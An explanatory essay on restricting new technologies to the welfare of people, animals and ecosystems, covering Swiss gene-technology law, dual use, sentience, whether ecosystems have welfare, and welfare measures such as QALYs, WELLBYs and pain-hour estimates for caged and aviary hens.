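# Restricting new technologies to human, animal and ecosystem welfare: specification and enforcement

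## What it means to restrict a technology to welfare

Switzerland regulates the genetic engineering of non-human organisms through the *Federal Act of 21 March 2003 on Non-Human Gene Technology* (Gene Technology Act). Under Article 1, the Act's purposes are to protect human beings, animals and the environment from abuses of gene technology, and "to serve the welfare of human beings, animals and the environment" when people apply it. Some ethical codes and designers set a stricter standard, that a new technology should serve only welfare.

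Value-restricted design means developing a technology so that it serves only a stated set of values, here the welfare of people, animals and ecosystems. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Such a restriction requires specification, which means setting a standard precise enough that a person could check a product against it, and enforcement, which means getting developers, users and states to keep to it. Either can succeed without the other. A ministry can fully enforce a ban on a listed chemical while an unlisted one does the damage. A duty never to harm any wild animal is clear, but there may be no inspector who could police it.

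### Aim, effects and uses

"Gene technology shall serve welfare" does not specify what must comply. It could be the developer's aim in building the technology. It could also be the technology's effects, wanted or unwanted, both when it works and when it fails, or the uses other people make of it once the developer no longer controls it.

The Swiss text contains elements of all three kinds of restriction, on uses, effects and aims. Its protection from abuses concerns uses. Article 6 of the Gene Technology Act restricts effects by requiring anyone who handles genetically modified organisms to do so in a way that cannot endanger people, animals or the environment. The same article allows experimental releases on conditions that include a contribution to biosafety research, which comes close to restricting the aim.

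A technology can comply on one of these counts and fail on another. A vaccine platform, for example, is a reusable base, such as a carrier virus or a strand of RNA, that developers adapt to a new disease by inserting a piece of the pathogen's genetic sequence. Platforms were critical to the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development, according to *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (2022), and the same technology may inform or enable the engineering of pathogens. Suppose a laboratory builds a platform solely to prevent disease, its vaccines save many lives, and nothing escapes from the laboratory. The platform complies in both aim and effects. If another group then uses the published methods to make a virus that spreads more easily, the platform fails a restriction that covers uses.

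A technology is dual use when the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) defines dual-use risk as potential harm from the misapplication of beneficial research, so a researcher's good intentions don't rule it out. Often the harmful use can't be separated from the beneficial one. *From Global Insights to Local Action*, a review of preparedness for H5N1 bird flu, attributes both the value and the danger of mRNA platforms to the ability to design and make vaccine sequences within days of identifying a pathogen.

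Developers partly choose how far their responsibility extends. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has put up to $3.1 billion into vaccine projects, and its biosecurity strategy (CEPI, 2024) accepts a responsibility to ensure that this money does not inadvertently cause the next epidemic through an accident or deliberate misuse. That responsibility covers the acts of other people, possibly including people CEPI has never met. CEPI is also planning an AI platform for vaccine development. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* (Carter and Olsen) supports equitable access to the platform for responsible users around the world, while acknowledging serious biosecurity risks from biological AI. Restricting the platform's uses then means deciding who gets access.

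Taken literally, a demand that nobody ever misuse a technology would stop a lot of medicine. One team synthesised horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, in the hope of developing a smallpox vaccine with fewer side effects than the current one. The worry was that the same methods might help someone rebuild smallpox. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* argues that the dual-use label should trigger a careful review at the start of a project rather than automatic refusal, because researchers cannot always avoid such risks. That seems right, so a workable restriction on uses has to concern how likely misuse is or what the developer did to prevent it.

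### Two readings of "solely"

Article 1 of the Swiss Act does not contain the word "solely", and anyone who adds it has to decide what it excludes. It could mean that the developer pursues no aim other than welfare (an exclusive reading), or that the developer may pursue other aims as long as none outweighs welfare (a priority reading).

The Swiss Act would be hard to reconcile with the exclusive reading, because its second paragraph adds freedom of choice for consumers, the prevention of product fraud, public information and respect for the dignity of living beings. Preventing fraud arguably serves human welfare in the end. This is harder to argue for dignity, since someone could violate a creature's dignity, as many people understand the word, without making its life any worse.

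Philosophers distinguish final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. The exclusive reading bars any final aim other than welfare. It cannot sensibly bar profit as a means, because a vaccine maker with salaries to pay must aim at revenue. A manufacturer that puts every surplus back into vaccines therefore complies, but one that seeks returns for their own sake does not, however many lives its vaccines save. Under the priority reading, both may operate, and compliance depends on particular decisions, such as whether a company kept using a cheaper ingredient after learning that it poisoned fish.

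Much the same applies to knowledge. The exclusive reading rules out an instrument used only to satisfy curiosity about how a moss regenerates, unless knowledge is itself part of a good human life, as some theories of welfare hold. The Swiss legislature leaned towards treating knowledge as a means, since the Act is to take account of the significance of research "for human beings, animals and the environment". The priority reading permits the moss research until it harms someone. An artist who engineers a glowing flower is in the same position as the moss researcher. The priority reading permits the flower but would stop a glowing rabbit if the procedure made the rabbit suffer.

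Defence is harder to classify because a weapon protects some people by threatening to injure others, and "human beings" in a welfare clause includes people of every nationality. A government can equate defence with its citizens' welfare only if it leaves out the people on the other side. A vaccine for soldiers easily passes on the priority reading, and it also passes on the exclusive reading if its purpose is to protect their health. A missile passes on the priority reading only if someone can show that it prevents more harm than it causes, which requires a rule for weighing one person's welfare against another's.

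The priority reading is far easier to enforce, because inspectors can examine decisions, which leave records, but would struggle to establish that an organisation of several thousand people has no other motive. However, a strict version leaves almost no room for other aims. If welfare must win every conflict, however little welfare is at stake, then a beautiful bridge that causes slightly more pollution than an ugly one must be rejected. Beauty could decide only in the rare case where two designs are exactly equal for people, animals and ecosystems. Most people drawn to the priority reading probably want a looser rule, under which other aims may not push welfare below some level or reduce it by more than some amount. Someone must then set that level or amount, because the word "solely" does not specify it.

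### Whether an artefact can carry a value

Restricting a technology by design means building the restriction into the product. Philosophers disagree about whether a product can contain a restriction, and Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014) presents both sides.

In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality thesis, that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. He considers the low overpasses on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly ordered so that buses from the inner city could not reach the beaches, though historians dispute the story. Pitt argues that the drawings show measurements, such as the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and that there is no principled way to tell which of them embodies a prejudice. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*,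 reduces this argument to two premises, that an artefact embodies a value in any interesting sense only if people can identify the value from the artefact, and that they cannot. Miller also objects that Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, which nearly settles the question in advance because artefacts do not endorse anything.

Pitt's better argument grants, for the sake of argument, that artefacts could embody values. A product passes through a call for bids, a design team, managers, a factory and a sales department, and people make value-laden choices at every step. The finished object would then embody so many values that singling out one would be arbitrary. An F-16 fighter can delight a crowd by flying over a football game or it can kill, depending on how people decide to use it. If Pitt is right, no examination of a product could establish that it is "for"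 welfare, but legislators can still restrict what engineers decide and what buyers do. He holds people responsible in both roles. When brakes fail, he blames the owner who skipped the inspection or the people who made, fitted or checked the brakes.

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, argue against the view that technology is value-neutral. They take this view to mean that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, so one good counterexample would refute it. They start from what an artefact is. A piece of steel has its mass and shape whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a knife only because somebody made it for cutting. The function belongs to the artefact as much as the steel does, and it already refers to human purposes. A knife's function can still be separated from whatever good the cutting achieves, but a sea dike's hardly can, because its function is protection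 from flooding and its value is safety from flooding.

Kroes and van de Poel distinguish the value that designers intend, the value embodied in the design, and the value that people realise in use. If builders want a dike to provide safety but miscalculate its height, safety is only an intended value. A well-designed dike that a town allows to decay still embodies safety but does not provide it. This distinction is attractive for restriction by design because an inspector could check the designed properties without having to establish anyone's intentions.

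Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, adds a reply to Pitt's demand to be shown the value. Biologists establish by ordinary research that the heart's function is to pump blood, although physics has no term for a function. Investigators can establish what spikes on a city bench are for in a similar way, and identifying the function also identifies the value. Heyndels also points out that artefacts acquire functions their inventors never intended. Most accounts deny that Alfred Nobel intended dynamite for killing people, yet killing became one of the uses that help explain why dynamite continued to exist. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, makes the related objection that if values depend on the designers' intentions, they are hard to detect from outside and cannot change later. Klenk would look at affordances, the actions that an artefact makes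 more likely in given circumstances. A regulator might also prefer this approach, since regulators can observe what people do with a product.

The sea dike seems to show that a design can embody a value. Pitt is right that many values are involved, but the contractor's interest in profit does not prevent anyone from checking whether the dike is high enough. The example gives less support to restricting a technology to welfare *only*, because a design that embodies safety may embody other values as well, and an army can still open a dike to flood an invader's road. Miller proposes that an artefact may be said to embody a value if its function is value-laden, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A measles vaccine plausibly passes this test, since it is good for little besides preventing measles. A platform that accepts almost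 any sequence does not, because its flexibility would suit a weapon maker as well as a vaccine maker. Design is therefore least useful for restricting flexible technologies, which are the ones people most want to restrict.

Each camp also suspects the other of excusing people from responsibility. Pitt thinks that people deny neutrality so that they can blame the machine, while Heyndels notes that developers can invoke neutrality to disown what their products do. Neither excuse follows, because the dike's designers chose its height whether or not it "has" a value.

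### The Collingridge dilemma

Designers have to build any restriction into a product early, before its effects are clear. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why they can seldom do both. A young technology is easy to alter, but its form is unsettled and its effects appear only once firms have put it into products, sold them widely and tied them into economic life. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has reached what Collingridge called entrenchment: other technologies and whole industries depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

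The dilemma applies differently to aim, effects and uses. A developer's aim can be examined from the start, so it is easy to restrict, but it predicts little. Effects emerge with scale, and harmful uses may not occur until someone has a motive. Dual use is in one respect an easier problem than side effects, because a competent reviewer can often infer from a capability what a hostile person might do with it before anyone has done it. The horsepox article recommends a review at the outset, which relies on this kind of inference. A reviewer could not similarly infer a side effect that appears only after millions of people have used a product.

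*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and which actors have the power to steer, and doubts that they still hold. When research has a practical purpose from the start, people can debate that purpose before there is a product. Collingridge himself proposed ways to keep a technology controllable rather than treating the dilemma as a reason to give up. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling draw on his work to help make innovation more accountable. In practice, the advice favours small, reversible steps.

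Welfare standards also change over time. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, observe that sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technologies only in the wake of the energy transition. Engineers then designed wind turbines primarily for sustainability, and turbine noise became a separate concern. A developer can therefore meet every welfare requirement during design and later fail one that nobody had anticipated.

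### The order of tasks

A developer or regulator applying the restriction must first decide whose welfare counts and what that welfare consists in. Design methods tend to skip this step. Umbrello (2018) points out in *Safe-(For Who?)-By-Design* that approaches for building values into technology consult human stakeholders, who propose human values, so animals are left out before design begins. The developer or regulator then needs measures of welfare for people and animals, and of condition for ecosystems. Ecosystem condition can be assessed without assuming that a forest has a welfare of its own. Because the measures will show gains for some and losses for others, the developer also needs a rule for conflicts before turning the standard into testable design requirements. Only then can engineers compare technical options and prefer those that lend themselves less to harm. Licences, contracts,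 product approval authorities and treaties between states have to cover what design leaves open.

A regulator often starts at the end of this sequence, with a finished product whose developer has already made most of these choices without writing them down. Because effects and standards both change after release, someone has to keep measuring and have the power to reopen the design.

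## Deciding whose welfare counts and what welfare is

Article 1 of the Swiss Gene Technology Act refers to the welfare of human beings, animals and the environment but does not define welfare. A developer who wants to comply needs a theory of what welfare is, a way to tell which animals have it, and an account of what it could mean for an environment.

### Three theories of welfare

Hedonists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains pleasant experiences and lacks unpleasant ones. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The usual entries on such a list include knowledge, play, friendship and achievement (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022, *Nonhuman Value*).

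Suppose a company wants to help Ruth, a widow of eighty who lives alone. A hedonist designer could build software that writes to her every day in the voice of an old friend, and would say it works if the letters cheer her up and she never discovers the trick. On the desire theory, the software fails if Ruth wants to hear from her actual friend, because her desire is about the world and not only her own state of mind. A desire theorist would ask Ruth what she wants, and might build a simpler telephone. An objective-list designer would count real friendship as good for her even if she prefers television, and might arrange transport to a choir where she could make friends.

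Suppose a laying hen is distressed by her cramped cage. A hedonist designer can enlarge the cage or alter the hen, by breeding or gene editing, so that the cage no longer distresses her. If the hen would feel equally good either way, hedonism gives no reason to prefer the larger cage. A desire theorist would look at what the hen tries to get, perhaps by testing how hard she will push a door to reach a nest, and then supply the nest. But a desire theorist also has trouble objecting to an altered hen that wants nothing her cage lacks. An objective-list theorist can object, because the altered hen still cannot forage, stretch her wings or bathe in dust.

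Eline de Jong, in 4TU.Ethics' *Connecting the dots* (2026), recommends a version of this last approach for animals, drawn from the capabilities approach, which assesses a life by what the individual is actually able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who helped found the capabilities approach, has listed central capabilities for people and for animals. A designer could turn such a list into a brief for a hen shed fairly directly. The obvious worry is that someone else writes the list, and a hen cannot dispute an entry the way Ruth can complain that she never liked choirs.

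The three theories lead to the same conclusion about an ordinary hen in an ordinary cage, so a farm inspector need not choose among them. They lead to different conclusions once a technology can change the mind instead of the surroundings, as gene technology can. A law on gene technology therefore needs a stated theory more than a law on cages does. A cautious legislator could require a product to do well on all three theories, and the edited hen would not meet that requirement.

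### Sentience as the test for animals

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Hedonists limit welfare to sentient beings, and many ethicists also use sentience as the test for moral standing, which means mattering morally for one's own sake and not only for one's usefulness to others. De Jong calls sentience a relatively uncontroversial threshold for including animals in design. Few people doubt that hens are sentient, but fish, crabs and flies are harder cases because biologists have no agreed way to detect feeling in a creature that cannot report it.

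In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a way to act without settling which creatures are sentient. He calls a creature a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the creature's welfare and design precautions. He counts all adult vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, most decapod crustaceans and all adult insects as candidates. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews the book at length.

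For fish, Birch relies largely on anatomy, namely the midbrain mechanisms they share with other vertebrates, and adds evidence from a small subset of species. For decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and crayfish, he draws on behaviour. When a hermit crab receives electric shocks in its borrowed shell, it trades off the voltage against the quality of the shell. The crab can sense the shock directly, but Birch argues that it must also represent the value of the shell it would lose and weigh that loss against staying. He treats this kind of evaluation as stronger evidence than flexible behaviour, which occurs throughout the animal kingdom.

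The argument for insects is an analogy with fish. All adult insects have a central complex, a brain structure that Birch compares to the vertebrate midbrain. It is not fully developed in larvae, so he lists them only as "investigation priorities", along with spiders, snails, nematode worms and one suborder of shrimps. Some of these animals may be just as sentient as the candidates, since they are classed differently partly because fewer people have studied them. Birch calls the inference about insects a judgement call that another expert panel might make differently.

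Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that the evidence is as strong as it seems. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board, presumably without feeling anything, and people constantly make unconscious trade-offs to keep their balance while walking. Several leading theories also tie consciousness to the connections among parts of a brain, not to a particular region. These are good reasons not to conclude that crabs and flies feel pain, but weaker reasons to reject the claim that they might, which is all that candidacy requires.

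Birch then sets out three principles. First, people should avoid causing gratuitous suffering, meaning suffering that comes from an indefensible activity or from a defensible one carried out without proportionate precautions. Second, anyone whose decision creates a risk of suffering for a sentience candidate is reckless or negligent if they do not consider what precautions would be proportionate. Third, informed, inclusive democratic processes, such as a citizens' panel of 150 to 450 people, should decide what is proportionate. The panel would reconsider when important new evidence appears.

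A developer could use this approach when choosing between a spray that kills adult mosquitoes and an agent that kills larvae. Adult mosquitoes are sentience candidates and larvae are not, so Birch's duty to consider precautions applies only to the spray, though new research on larvae could extend it to the larval agent. The approach has also had some effect on policy. A 2021 report by Birch and colleagues on octopuses, crabs and their relatives appears to have changed how the United Kingdom treats those animals.

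What Birch's caution requires depends almost entirely on the meaning of "proportionate". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that caution about hurting fish favours banning some kinds of fishing, while caution about restricting people's liberty favours allowing them until the evidence of pain is stronger. Birch also does not clearly choose between ordinary expected-value reasoning and a stricter precautionary rule. Expected-value reasoning, which multiplies each outcome by its probability, already recommends giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 10. The stricter rule would recommend giving up 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, where the expected loss is only 5.

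The choice of panel matters at least as much. There are roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each had a 10 per cent chance of possessing one-millionth of human sentience, a panel with seats in proportion to expected sentience would have about a hundred representatives of insects for each representative of people. Panels of human citizens will probably protect established human interests instead. With either kind of panel, a developer would still need a rule for how much an insect's welfare counts against a person's when the two conflict. Birch's test is more useful for deciding which animals a developer has to consider.

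### Whether an ecosystem can have welfare

Hardly anyone thinks that a marsh has feelings or desires, and without them it has no welfare under hedonism or the desire theory. Any case for ecosystem welfare therefore depends on the idea that things can go well or badly for something that has neither.

The American conservationist Aldo Leopold gave the best-known argument for caring about ecosystems directly. In the "land ethic" of *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he extended the moral community to soils, waters, plants and animals, and judged actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. Owe and colleagues place him among the ecocentrists, who argue that value should be found at the scale of the ecosystem because no organism survives without one. Leopold's standard concerns how people should treat land, so one can accept it without believing that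 land has a welfare.

Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 argument is more directly about welfare and starts from single organisms. *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* (McShane, 2014) reconstructs it. Pleasure and pain evolved because they steer an animal towards what keeps it alive and away from what threatens it. Chemical signalling does the same for an amoeba. Goodpaster concludes that pleasure is like applause for a job well done, and that an organism's interests lie in the job itself, which is staying alive. If he is right, a plant or an amoeba has interests even though it feels nothing.

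Paul Taylor developed this into biocentrism, the view that all living things have moral standing. He held that every organism is a goal-directed centre of life with a good of its own, and that all organisms have equal worth. As DRZE's *Biocentrism* summarises the position, organisms strive to preserve themselves and reproduce. Critics reply that nobody could live as though every organism counted equally, because people must eat or displace other organisms to live. Taylor's view also gives no direct support to the welfare of ecosystems, because the good he describes belongs to individual organisms, and he criticised ecocentrists for neglecting individuals.

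Holmes Rolston argued that species and ecosystems have value as wholes. He held that a species has something like an organism's striving, since its members sacrifice themselves to reproduce their kind, and that lost species are irreplaceable. *Duties to Ecosystems* describes organisms as driving the ecosystem by pushing to enlarge their own share, while the system limits each one but leaves it a place. That order may well be valuable, but it is a further claim that the order is good *for the ecosystem*, as water is good for a tree.

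The philosopher John Basl has argued against taking that step. *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* sets two conditions that something without feelings must meet to have a welfare. Its good must not depend on what people care about, and it must not reduce to the good of something else. A well-oiled engine fails the second condition if oil is good for the engine only because drivers want to get to work. A thing with goals of its own would meet both conditions, so the argument depends on where goals come from when there is no mind to set them.

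The usual way to distinguish a function from a by-product is by natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today as a result of what pumping did for earlier animals. Similarly, a maple grows upwards to reach sunlight, and its welfare lies in the ends that selection gave it. The maple also shades the ferns below, but it did not evolve to do so. Elliott Sober, Harley Cahen and Jay Odenbaugh argue that the apparent goals of an ecosystem, such as the steady water level of a marsh, are by-products of what its organisms do. Ecosystems do not reproduce, so they have no differences in reproductive success for selection to act on.

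According to Dunnington's review of Basl's 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl himself concludes that selection operates on some groups of organisms, rarely on species and never on ecosystems. He also accepts that if selection can give a weed a welfare, people who select designs can give one to a corkscrew, and he infers that having a welfare in this thin sense does not bring moral standing. So even if a biologist found selection among marshes, Basl would not conclude that anyone owes a marsh anything.

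Several replies criticize the reliance on selection. McShane points out that biologists now distinguish three kinds of "unit" of selection: replicators, which copy themselves; interactors, which meet the environment directly; and the things that manifest adaptations over time. On most accounts only genes are replicators. Organisms can be interactors, but so can groups and perhaps ecosystems, and the things that manifest adaptations are species or genes. None of these categories includes organisms but excludes all larger wholes. Basl agrees that selection cannot single out organisms, but thinks that whole ecosystems are still unlikely to qualify and that beehives and close symbiotic communities have a better chance.

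McShane's other objection seems stronger. A selected goal reflects what helped an organism's ancestors, and in a changing climate, behaviour that serves that goal may kill the organism, so it is odd to call the behaviour good for it. Laboratory-made organisms raise a related problem, which Basl and Ronald Sandler call the symmetry puzzle. Two bacteria could be identical except that one evolved and the other was engineered, and on the selection account only the evolved one would have interests. Anyone applying the account to gene technology would have to check a cell's history before deciding whether it could be harmed.

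Other philosophers give organisational accounts of goals, on which a system has goals if it persists because of the way its parts now work together, whatever its history. *Teleology and biocentrism* (Holm 2017) examines such an account as a basis for the good of living things. Basl concedes that collectives may also have goals on accounts of this type. *Ecosystem Health* (McShane 2004) argues that an ecosystem can be literally healthy, and that health is a kind of well-being. McShane holds that an ecosystem can have a good of its own even though people decide where one ecosystem stops and the next begins. Dunnington adds that a religious believer could ground an ecosystem's purpose in selection by God instead of by nature, though a regulator in a secular state could hardly rely on that.

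These replies weaken the argument from selection, but, as McShane acknowledges, they do not establish that ecosystems have welfare. A defender still has to show that a given state is good for the ecosystem and not merely for people who use or admire it. *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function* (2025) lists four rival theories of what a function in an ecosystem is. The word "welfare" may also not suit ecosystems. In *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, Dussault discusses the philosopher Wayne Sumner's criticism of attempts to derive a creature's good from its biological functions. If welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it, a marsh probably has no welfare of its own, because the lives in it are those of its organisms.

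How we define an ecosystem's welfare affects practical decisions. At the edge of the Colorado plains, where McShane lives, restoration projects often return farmland to the shortgrass prairie that preceded it. Ecologists could once assume that what had grown there would do well there again. As the climate warms, the old prairie may no longer survive, and a different mix of species might do better. Someone who has to choose between them "for the ecosystem's welfare" needs to know what that welfare is, and no theory has yet given an answer that most philosophers accept.

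### Two kinds of value in one phrase

Owe and colleagues sort theories of nonhuman value by where the value comes from and by whether the things valued are natural or artificial. Subject-based theories start from the views of beings who can hold moral views, so they need a way to choose those beings, find out what they think and settle their disagreements, as a democracy does by voting. Object-based theories treat something as valuable whether or not anyone values it. Either kind of theory can cover natural things, such as wolves and reefs, or artificial ones, such as robots and cities.

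The division between subjects and objects is between kinds of theory, not between animals and ecosystems. A hedonist's concern for a hen is object-based, because on that view suffering is bad whatever anybody thinks of it, and an ecocentrist's concern for a reef is object-based too. Within the object-based theories, Owe and colleagues list wellbeing and ecosystems separately, because wellbeing belongs to individuals while an ecosystem is a whole. The phrase "human, animal and ecosystem welfare" combines a value from each heading and uses "welfare", a synonym for wellbeing, for both. The desire theory is a further complication, because Owe and colleagues class it as subject-based.

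Ecosystems are easy to include under a subject-based theory, because they count if enough people value them for their own sake. Many people apparently value nonhumans this way. In a Swedish study that Owe and colleagues cite, only 4 per cent of adults gave animal welfare no value of its own, and 49.3 per cent valued it equally with human welfare. The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity refers to the intrinsic value of biological diversity, and Ecuador's constitution recognises rights of nature. But this kind of value depends on opinion, so an ecosystem such as a bog would no longer count if too few people valued it for its own sake.

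Most technology codes avoid these problems by not mentioning nonhumans. *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe, 2021) summarises a survey by Owe and Seth Baum. They found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 40 of 45 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and 38 of the 44 chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. The handbook chapters that did give nonhumans dedicated attention discussed AI systems, not animals or ecosystems.

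One exception was the Montréal Declaration, under which AI "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". Owe suggests stronger wording that would make the wellbeing and flourishing of all sentient life *and the natural environment* the main objective. The Declaration's wording refers to one kind of value, and it is roughly clear who it covers. Owe's wording protects more but has the same ambiguity as the Swiss Act.

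### Repairing the list

A welfare clause could treat ecosystems as means to the welfare of sentient beings, which can justify a lot of protection. Oxford Public Philosophy points out that even if only individual animals matter for their own sakes, ecological wholes can still matter a great deal for the sake of the animals in them. The clause would still be about welfare alone, and an inspector could check a river without tracing every effect to individual animals. But the protection lapses where an ecosystem supports little sentient life or where a substitute would serve the animals equally well. McShane observes that, on this view, a flourishing planet with no conscious creatures would have no value.

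Alternatively, the drafter could give ecosystems a value other than welfare. The clause would then require developers to serve the welfare of people and animals and to maintain the condition of ecosystems. Condition means the state of an ecosystem's living and non-living parts, measured against a reference state. According to McShane, defenders of this choice must explain why biodiversity, for instance, is good if it benefits nobody, and how much it counts when it conflicts with somebody's welfare.

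Admitting ecosystems as a value besides welfare also undermines the word "solely". An artist can then ask why beauty is not on the list, and a botanist can ask the same about knowledge. The drafter can reply "because we chose ecosystems", and legislators often give answers like that, but the restriction is then a list of approved values and no longer follows from a single idea.

The drafter could also drop ecosystems and write "people and animals", which is the clearest wording. In theory this protects ecosystems as much as treating them as a means to human and animal welfare does, because harm to a wetland still counts whenever it harms a person or an animal. In practice a regulator would have to show which people or animals the damage had hurt, which is difficult when a chemical slowly alters the soil and the effects reach birds ten years later.

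Of these options, giving ecosystems a separate value best fits laws such as the Swiss Act, since legislators seem to have wanted to protect the environment without any theory about whether ecosystems have experiences. A designer who means "only welfare" should treat ecosystems as means to human and animal welfare and accept that some of them will get little protection.

However the drafter handles ecosystems, the list of people, animals and ecosystems may still leave out beings that have welfare. Birch's sentience candidates include brain organoids, which are clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, if they have a working brain stem or an artificial equivalent. An organoid is not clearly a person or an animal. Birch also includes AI systems with the features that certain theories, such as global workspace theory, treat as markers of consciousness. On that theory, a mind is conscious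 when information becomes available across its many specialised parts.

In Next Big Idea Club's *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that people should give at least minimal moral consideration to many near-future AI systems. Experts disagree widely about whether any machine could feel. If one could, manufacturers might make millions of copies of it, and Owe and colleagues warn that the welfare of the copies could then outweigh that of natural beings. A drafter who wrote "all sentient beings" instead of "people and animals" would cover any sentient organoids and machines without having to decide now whether any exist, though somebody would have to keep checking.

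## Measuring the welfare of people and animals and the condition of ecosystems

After deciding whose welfare counts, a regulator needs a way to tell whether a product has made anyone better or worse off. Health economists, animal scientists and ecologists have developed their measures separately, so they use different units, such as years of healthy life, hours of pain and fractions of species lost. Each measure also requires a judgement that no instrument can provide, such as how bad a broken bone feels to a hen or which past year to compare a marsh with.

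### People

Health economists measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year lived in full health. They multiply each year of life by a weight, which is 1 for full health, 0 for being dead and negative for states that people consider worse than death. The weights come from surveys. In a common method called the time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with, say, constant back pain. If people typically answer eight, constant back pain gets a weight of 0.8.

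If a new implant raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for the five years she would have lived anyway, and gives her two more years at 0.8, the gain is (5 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.8) = 2.6 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

The main objection to the QALY is that it undervalues the lives of disabled people. If a disability carries a weight of 0.6, a treatment that adds ten years to a disabled person's life counts as 6 QALYs, while the same treatment counts as 10 for someone without the disability. A developer who maximised QALYs would save the person without the disability first. In 2010 the United States Congress barred Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, from using such a measure as a threshold for coverage. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting every added year as 1, but the total then leaves out any improvement in the quality of those years.

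The QALY also covers only health. A telephone that lets Ruth, the lonely widow, talk to her friends may improve her life a lot without changing any of her answers on a health questionnaire. The wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) is broader. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If a quieter road surface raises the satisfaction of 200 residents from 7.0 to 7.3 for two years, the gain is 200 × 0.3 × 2 = 120 WELLBYs. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the gain would be worth about £1.6 million.

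This calculation assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way and that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8, but neither assumption is obviously true. Someone who has lived beside a motorway for thirty years may report a 7 because she has stopped expecting quiet, and may report a 7 again after the new surface is laid because she now expects more. A high score also doesn't show that the person's satisfaction has a good basis, since Ruth might report an 8 because of the fake letters.

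### Animals

In 1994 David Mellor and Cam Reid proposed what became the Five Domains model, originally to predict how much a procedure would harm laboratory animals. An assessor examines an animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions, and uses them to infer the fifth domain, its mental state. For example, ammonia in a hen shed is part of the physical environment, and from it the assessor infers that the hens' eyes and throats sting. The model also covers good experiences, such as the comfort of a dust bath.

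The Five Domains model helps assessors find harms that a designer might overlook. Assessors grade the harms but do not add up the grades, so they cannot use the model to decide whether a shed with less ammonia but more broken bones is an improvement.

The Welfare Footprint Institute developed a method that estimates the total time an average animal spends at each of four intensities of pain. "Pain" here includes fear, frustration and other bad feelings. A hen, for example, can ignore *annoying* pain most of the time. She is aware of *hurtful* pain most of the time but still eats and forages, though less well. *Disabling* pain overrides almost everything else and prevents all enjoyment. *Excruciating* pain, such as that from scalding, is normally intolerable even for a few seconds.

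For each harm, researchers estimate how long it lasts and how much of that time the animal spends at each intensity of pain. They then multiply these times by prevalence, the share of animals affected. A hen that breaks her keel, or breastbone, spends an estimated 2,248 hours in hurtful pain. If 40 per cent of caged hens break it, the average caged hen spends 0.4 × 2,248 = 899 hours in such pain from this injury.

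### The hen calculation

The institute compared conventional cages, furnished cages and indoor aviaries. A conventional cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. A furnished cage adds a little space, a nest and perches, while an aviary is a cage-free barn with one or more levels. The comparison covers a laying phase of 40 to 60 weeks and selected serious harms, including fractures, pecking wounds, abdominal infection, the lack of a nest, and the final catching and transport. The table gives hours per average hen. The cage figures are the sums of the institute's estimates for each harm, and the aviary figures are calculated by subtracting the reported reduction from the cage figures.

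| Intensity | Conventional cage | Aviary | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 0.05 | 0.04 | almost none |
| Disabling | 431 | 156 | 275 |
| Hurtful | 4,053 | 1,740 | 2,313 |
| Annoying | 6,667 | 2,022 | 4,645 |

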